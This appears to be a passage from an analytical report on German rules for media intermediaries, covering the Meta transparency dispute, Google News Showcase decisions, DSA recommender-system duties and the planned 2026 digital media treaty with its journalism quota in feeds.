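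At the same meeting, ZAK dismissed complaints by four regional publishers about Google News Showcase, a part of Google News in which Google pays publishers to present selected articles. The four had not tried to join, and Google had no duty to invite them. The commission also considered Showcase a media platform rather than an intermediary, so § 94 did not apply.

Later complaints therefore fell under § 82, the corresponding rule for media platforms. MA HSH's *Bericht 2025* counts more than 50, of which the authority had closed 28 by December 2025. In 2024 the authority found that Google's minimum reach requirement for participants discriminated against smaller, mainly local publishers, and Google changed it. In 2025 it accepted Google's requirement that a publication focus on political and current news of public interest. It is still examining how Google pays participants.

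These two decisions are relevant to the example of the quality criterion. Both conditions applied to all publishers and kept many out, but the authority found one unfair and the other legitimate. Supervisors can evidently judge some criteria without a theory of the ideal ranking. But admission is easier to judge than ranking, because a publisher is either in the programme or not, while a newspaper can appear anywhere in a feed and move several times a day.

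### The dispute over Facebook's notice

The transparency duty has led to a court dispute. In 2024 MA HSH formally objected that Facebook's information on how it selects content was inadequate and hard to reach. Meta, Facebook's parent company, sued and asked the administrative court in Schleswig to suspend the decision while the case was pending. It argued, among other things, that EU law took precedence over § 93.

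In June 2025 the court refused. It could not settle the question of EU law in summary proceedings, but it gave more weight to the public interest in transparency and saw no unreasonable burden for Meta. The higher administrative court rejected Meta's appeal on 18 December 2025. According to MA HSH, the judges found that the information had not been easy to notice or directly accessible, and that its content was superficial and full of stock phrases.

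Meta had updated the notice on 4 June 2025, but the court saw strong signs that the new version also breached § 93 (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). The function "Why am I seeing this post?" had been available only in the app. In 2020, Dreyer and Schulz expected explanations of this kind to be easier to understand than a general notice but harder to make accessible, because each one has to appear in a different place.

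The case shows that an authority needs few resources to enforce the duty towards users. It can count the clicks needed to reach a notice and read the text, without having to know how Facebook ranked a particular post. The criticism of stock phrases is also a reason to describe criteria rather than aims, since a statement of aims easily becomes a stock phrase. The judges justified the need for transparency partly by the danger of filter bubbles, for which the evidence is weak. The argument for the notice doesn't depend on that danger, because users may want to know why they see a post even if their feed shows them a wide range of views.

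Philipp Bratek, a lawyer at MA HSH, compares the notice to the list of ingredients on food. He expects it to inform users and to let people who publish videos recognise whether a platform disadvantages them. He says his authority wants as much precise information as possible, while the platforms want to reveal no more than they must. The needs of the two readers conflict here again, because the most precise notice will not be the one that most users understand.

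Meta has made a first adjustment, and its main lawsuit is pending. Raue's *Meta must make Facebook more transparent for the time being*, a note by the law firm that represents the authority, lists three EU laws that the court left to the main proceedings: the E-Commerce Directive, the DSA and the regulation on platforms and business customers. Dreyer and Schulz had pointed to the risk of a conflict with EU law in 2020 and recommended a closer examination, as the European Commission had already raised open questions about the German rules. Of their forecasts, this one now matters most in court, because Meta could still win on EU law even if its notice was as poor as the judges thought.

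### Calls for stronger powers

Müller-Terpitz thinks the rules matter in practice because broadcasters can use them, with the authorities' help, to defend themselves when an intermediary unfairly hinders their content. He is more critical of how the rules are enforced. Media representatives welcomed the rules but wanted stricter enforcement. The authorities know far less about the algorithms than the companies do, and may investigate on their own initiative only in obvious cases. He suggests considering a reversal of the burden of proof, so that once an authority had presented well-founded facts, the company would have to show that it had not discriminated.

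Müller-Terpitz also finds § 94 too narrow, because it covers only the criteria that § 93 requires companies to publish. An intermediary that demands a share of a broadcaster's advertising revenue might not fall under it. He would therefore replace the two forms of discrimination in § 94 with a general ban modelled on § 82. This would have helped with Google News Showcase, where the applicable rule depended on whether the service was classed as a "platform" or an "intermediary". It would also give the authorities more of the discretion over fairness that Dreyer and Schulz distrusted.

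In May 2025, the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia (Landesanstalt für Medien NRW) set out its own demands in *Medienintermediäre in die Verantwortung nehmen*. The paper calls the definition of discrimination sufficiently clear and identifies poor enforcement as the problem. The authority wants the MStV to oblige platforms to help establish the facts by supplying information that shows there was no discrimination. It also wants a general power to investigate on its own initiative, since some media companies cannot or will not complain. The paper states that authorities can currently act only on a complaint, but it omits the exception for obvious cases, which MA HSH had used against Google.

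A wider power to investigate would help with discrimination that is not obvious. Requiring companies to help establish the facts would address the lack of information that Dreyer and Schulz described, but only if the companies kept records of past versions and tests. Without those records, a platform could truthfully say that it no longer knew how it had ranked an article on a given day. The records would still not be enough to determine whether a criterion was unfair.

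Landesanstalt für Medien NRW also points to the suspicion that Elon Musk favours his own posts on his platform X. The authority asks whether the ban should extend beyond journalism to other content with a strong influence on opinion. The states wanted to compare journalistic offerings only with one another, but Dreyer and Schulz noted in 2020 that the wording of § 94 doesn't clearly say so and that favouring other content can also reduce diversity. If § 94 also allows comparison with other content, a newspaper that loses visibility to Musk's posts might already have grounds for a complaint.

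## EU duties on recommender systems and the German reform of 2026

The DSA is one of the EU laws at issue in Meta's dispute over § 93. It has applied to the first very large platforms since August 2023 and to other platforms since February 2024. Like the MStV, it regulates how services rank content, but its main purpose is to protect users and society from harm, while the MStV's ranking rules serve diversity of opinion.

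### The duties applied to a video app

Suppose a company in Ireland runs a video app with 60 million monthly users in the EU. The app predicts how many seconds a user will watch each clip and ranks the clips from longest to shortest predicted time. For a 15-year-old who has watched a few fitness videos, it predicts 50 seconds for a clip on extreme dieting, 35 for a prank and 12 for a local newspaper's report on a school closure, so the diet clip comes first and the newspaper report last.

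Article 27 requires the company to explain the main parameters of its recommender system in its terms and conditions, in plain language. It must name the most important criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. The company would have to disclose that it ranks by predicted watch time and explain why, perhaps because longer viewing brings in more advertising. § 93 requires no such reasons. If the app offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them directly in the feed. A feed without any journalism can still comply with Article 27 if the explanation is correct.

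Under Article 38, very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The app could show the newest clips from accounts the user follows. The 15-year-old would then see the diet clip only if they followed its maker, and the report on the school closure only if they followed the newspaper. Article 38 lets users opt out of profiling, but it doesn't make their feeds more diverse.

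Under Articles 34 and 35, the company must assess at least once a year what systemic risks its service, including the recommender system, poses to elections, health, minors and fundamental rights, among them media freedom and pluralism. If it finds, for example, that people who finish one diet clip get eight more among their next twenty, it must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as limiting diet clips to one in twenty. The company chooses the measure, and the European Commission can challenge it. Pluralism is only one of many interests to be assessed, and the newspaper gains no right to a fair place in the feed. Under § 94, it could at least complain about a criterion that unfairly hindered it.

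Article 37 requires a yearly audit by an independent organisation, at the company's expense. The auditors get access to data and premises, so they can examine internal tests that a state media authority might never see. If their opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to set out what it will change or to justify leaving things as they are. But the auditors check compliance with the DSA, so they have little reason to ask whether local papers lose out to national ones.

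Article 40 lets regulators access data and demand an explanation of how a recommender system works and how the company tests it. Researchers can also apply for internal data to study systemic risks, once a regulator has vetted them. This could remove some of the obstacles that Dreyer and Schulz described in 2020, because internal data can show which users received which test version. A study of the app's effect on media pluralism would qualify, but a state media authority couldn't use the researchers' route to collect evidence for a single newspaper's complaint.

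Article 28 also requires platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 recommend giving more weight to what young people expressly say they want to see than to their observed behaviour. In the app, pressing "not interested" on a diet clip would count for more than the 50 seconds spent watching it. This would protect the 15-year-old from a harmful series of clips, even if no news replaced them.

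The Commission has started to apply these duties to the design of feeds. In preliminary findings of February 2026, it considered TikTok's design addictive and in breach of the DSA because of its endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. TikTok can reply before the Commission makes a final decision. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and its obstacles to researchers. It was still investigating X's recommender system and widened that investigation in January 2026. Neither case concerned whether a particular news provider had a fair position.

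### What Dreyer has written on EU law

Dreyer edits a commentary on the DSA and its sister regulation, the Digital Markets Act, with Tobias Mast, Matthias C. Kettemann and Schulz. Mast (2024), in *Publikationen*, says it is about 1,800 pages long and lists the introduction and the commentary on Articles 14 (terms and conditions) and 25 (design of online interfaces) as his own. Each author in such a commentary is responsible for their own articles, so we can't infer from Dreyer's editorship which articles he wrote or what he thinks about the rest.

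No statement by Dreyer on the DSA's recommender duties or audits has come to light. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's profile of him mentions his research on transparency duties only in general terms. However, he commented on the draft of the German law implementing the DSA, together with Mast, Kettemann and Schulz, in *Zum DDG-Referentenentwurf des BMDV vom 1. August 2023* (2023).

In a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published in English in 2019, Dreyer and Schulz examined what the EU's General Data Protection Regulation achieves for automated decisions. The regulation's special rule on these covers only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, so a recommender system's choice of the next clip will rarely qualify. Dreyer and Schulz also found that the regulation protects individuals but is poorly suited to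 protecting groups or social goals such as diversity. Article 38 of the DSA takes its definition of profiling from this regulation, which helps explain why the article does so little for diversity.

In a 2021 article, Amélie Heldt and Dreyer examined the advantages and limits of independent bodies that would decide disputes over deleted or restricted posts for several platforms at once. Such a body can establish whether a deleted post broke a rule. Disputes about ranking would be harder to decide, because each item's place depends on all the others and differs from user to user.

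Dreyer has written far more about minors. *The best is yet to come* (Dreyer, Andresen and Wysocki 2022) discusses the change in regulatory approaches, including the April 2021 transfer of the rules for video-sharing platforms from state to federal law. When the states revised their own plans for protecting minors in November 2023, Dreyer and Schulz found that their earlier questions about legal feasibility and practicability remained. Dreyer's 2026 book, *No Child's Play*, examines the legal rules together with actual media use and technical developments.

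### Standards for a democratic public sphere

Dreyer's most general account of what media law should achieve is *Normative Leitbilder der Europäischen Medienordnung* (Heldt et al., 2021), a paper he wrote with Heldt, Schulz and Theresa Josephine Seipp for Germany's 2020 presidency of the EU Council. They derive standards from the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They argue that media diversity remains important but can no longer guarantee a functioning public sphere by itself, because intermediaries combine private messages, journalism and new forms of public communication in one service.

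For Heldt and colleagues, freedom includes choosing one's own sources and using media unobserved. It also requires that no single company or group gain a controlling influence on the formation of opinion. When an intermediary only orders other people's content, they want to judge its power by its capacity to influence others' decisions, the political agenda and users' perceptions and preferences, rather than by the concepts developed for publishers. They also warn that governments can exploit a dominant private platform for their own communication, a danger that the German debate on discrimination tends to neglect. Competition law helps against concentrated power but isn't enough, because it protects economic competition rather than competition between views.

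Another standard is that everyone should have an equal chance to take part in public debate, as speaker and as listener. Systematic discrimination against certain views threatens this, but the equality rules that bind the state do not directly apply to private companies. Legislators therefore have to decide how far to extend such duties to them.

The standards can also conflict. Diversity requires that the relevant views appear in public debate, and openness requires that the debate stay accessible to everyone, including minorities. Heldt and colleagues note that selection by market success and attention tends to push minority opinions out. They also observe that discussions about intermediaries increasingly turn to giving certain media content priority, which they describe as positive discrimination. The states now plan to reserve places for recognised media. In the video app, such places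 would bring in the newspaper but might push out an unknown activist whose view no newspaper reports.

### Part 1 and Part 2 of the reform

The states are working on two treaties that share the name "Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrag" (digital media treaty). The heads of the state governments approved the draft of Part 1 on 25 June 2026, and the state parliaments received it that summer. Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein's *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026) informed the parliament in Kiel a few days after the approval, and Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026) followed in August. Neither document uses the words "Part 1", but the Berlin document mentions the public consultation held from 23 June to 31 July 2025, which identifies the draft as Part 1.

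Part 1 mainly adapts German law to EU rules on media freedom, political advertising and AI. The states intend to sign it by January 2027, and it is due to take effect on 1 August 2027. For intermediaries, it adds a reference in § 94 to the European Media Freedom Act. Under that Act, a very large platform must generally give a recognised media provider reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting its content for breaching the platform's terms. This duty doesn't cover a ranking that puts the content last because few people would watch it.

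Part 1 also gives the state media authorities a legal basis for KIVI, their AI tool for finding unlawful content. Platforms would have to provide interfaces for it on request, where technically and economically reasonable. The interface delivers data such as the content, its address and users' interactions with it, but no ranking weights or test versions. It would therefore be of little help in working out why the newspaper came last on a given day.

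Part 2 contains the larger changes for intermediaries. In October 2025 civil servants from the states presented 29 proposals in *Vorschläge und Optionen für ein Maßnahmenpaket zur Sicherung der kommunikativen Grundlagen* (2025) of the Rundfunkkommission, the states' joint commission on broadcasting policy. The civil servants suggested bringing § 94 closer to the general ban on discrimination for media platforms and expressly forbidding intermediaries to favour their own content. They also considered tying the transparency duty more closely to each user's own feed. The Rundfunkkommission (2025) took note of the proposals and aimed for a decision in the summer of 2026. By November a draft of Part 2 was out for consultation.

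The reform also covers AI services. taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reported in September that the states wanted to regulate providers of AI-based information systems. The 2025 proposals included treating some of these providers as media intermediaries, creating a new category for those whose answers amount to content of their own, and requiring them to name and link their sources. Die medienanstalten (2026) also recommend considering a separate category for AI-generated content. The distinction matters because § 94 concerns the treatment of other people's offerings, while an AI answer may replace them.

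### One recommendation in five

The draft of Part 2 would require platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to show journalism in personal feeds at regular intervals. According to Menschen Machen Medien's *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen* (2026), at least every fifth recommendation would have to come from a provider with "public value" status, though the states have not settled the exact share. Users could favour or hide particular sources and, according to the state chancellery of Rhineland-Palatinate, switch the feature off entirely. Rules of this kind currently apply to menus such as those on smart TVs.

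The draft would also require platforms to allow free links from posts to journalistic content on other sites, including paywalled content, and forbid them to rank a post lower for containing such a link. An authority could test for lower ranking fairly easily by comparing otherwise similar posts with and without links. The campaign group Save Social wants the protection to cover all links, so that clubs, artists and private individuals benefit too. Dreyer and Schulz made a similar point in 2018 about travel firms, which lacked the protection that journalism had.

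In November 2026, Schulz, Dreyer, Jasmin Hamid Habib, Kettemann and Mast commented on the draft in *Stellungnahme zum Digitalen Medien-Staatsvertrag Teil 2*. The opinion covers both the MStV and the states' treaty on the protection of minors.

The quota would avoid much of the problem of proof that Dreyer and Schulz raised about § 94. Suppose the 15-year-old watches 100 clips a day in the video app and three come from providers with public value status. The authority could count them and see that the feed is 17 short of the quota, without knowing the ranking weights. It would need records of real feeds and the machine-readable labels that the draft requires from providers.

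The app could, however, meet the quota without showing the user any news. Within the reserved places, it could still choose by predicted watch time and show a public broadcaster's football clip instead of the report on the school closure. The states have not yet decided whether the recommended items must focus on content with a particular influence on opinion. Without such a condition, the app could fill all 20 places with entertainment and sport from recognised providers, but applying one would require someone to decide which items qualify.

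The draft bases the choice of providers on their investment in news, documentaries, regional information, editorial staff and accessibility. The media lawyer Jan Christopher Kalbhenn, who wants the quota tried, considers these criteria quantitative and free of political judgment. Jörg Frederik Ferreau, also a media lawyer, insists that the status must not depend on a provider's political leaning. He objects to granting it automatically to press offerings that follow the Press Council's code, a point on which the states also disagree, or to public channels that specialise in entertainment. Such providers may not meet the investment criteria, and treating them better than others could breach the constitutional guarantee of equality.

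Quantitative criteria reduce but don't remove the danger that Dreyer and Schulz saw in 2018, of a state deciding what the right selection is. The share of one in five is itself a political decision about how a feed should look. Authorities could also withdraw the status for lasting and serious breaches of journalistic principles, which would require them to judge the content. The users' right to switch the feature off is the better safeguard, since it leaves the final decision to them. It also lets people who avoid news continue to do so.

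Part 2 would also change the supervisory bodies. Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026) describes plans to make the expert commissions on the protection of minors and on media concentration purely advisory and let the heads of the state media authorities decide instead. The plans have drawn criticism. Bitkom (2026), the association of German digital companies, called an update of the MStV overdue.

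### Whether German diversity rules can bind foreign platforms

The quota is of little use if it binds only German companies, because the large platforms are mostly established in Ireland. The country-of-origin principle in the EU's E-Commerce Directive generally makes Ireland responsible for regulating them. Another member state may intervene against a specific service on certain grounds, such as the protection of minors, but must normally first ask Ireland to act. In November 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled against Austria, holding that a member state cannot use this exception for general rules covering a whole category of services. §§ 93 and 94 and the planned quota are all general rules of this kind.

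In 2020 Dreyer and Schulz had already recommended examining the conflict with EU law more closely, but they did not conclude that the German rules were invalid. In the 2021 paper, Heldt and colleagues are more favourable to the states, writing that EU law recognises media diversity as an important value but that the power to regulate it lies with the member states. The two positions are compatible, because a state that has the power to regulate media may still have to respect the single market when it does so.

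Busch and Oster go further in their 2026 opinion for the state media authorities. According to the English summary from die medienanstalten, they conclude that measures to ensure pluralism fall outside the country-of-origin principle and remain open to national legislation. They rely on the current case law of the Court of Justice and raise constitutional concerns about reading the principle too broadly. By contrast, their solution for the protection of minors is that the legislature may pass general rules, which bind a particular provider only once an authority has issued a specific measure against it.

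The directive's text considerably supports their conclusion on pluralism, since it does not affect national measures that defend pluralism and comply with EU law. Deciding which measures qualify is harder. A quota for journalism in feeds serves pluralism quite directly, but a duty to explain ranking criteria does so only if the explanation helps users or supervisors secure diversity. Dreyer and Schulz doubted that a notice would help either group much.

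A separate objection is that the DSA harmonises the rules for online services within its scope, so member states may not simply add requirements on the same matters. Its recitals allow national rules that pursue other legitimate public interests, and the German states can argue that diversity is one. A platform can reply that Article 27 already regulates the explanation of recommender systems and that Article 34 already covers media pluralism. § 93 is more vulnerable to this objection than § 94 because it covers almost the same subject as Article 27, whereas the DSA contains nothing comparable to § 94's ban on discrimination against journalistic offerings.

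A ruling against § 93 could still weaken § 94, which relies on the criteria published under § 93. In its 2025 paper, the Rundfunkkommission pointed to a case before the Court of Justice on enforcing § 93 against intermediaries outside Germany and said it wanted to review the link between the two rules. It also called for clearer limits to the country-of-origin principle in EU law and for rules on the findability of media content that bind services established abroad. The legal position is uncertain, and if the Court reads the exception for pluralism narrowly, the states could pass the quota and still be unable to enforce it against Instagram, TikTok or YouTube.
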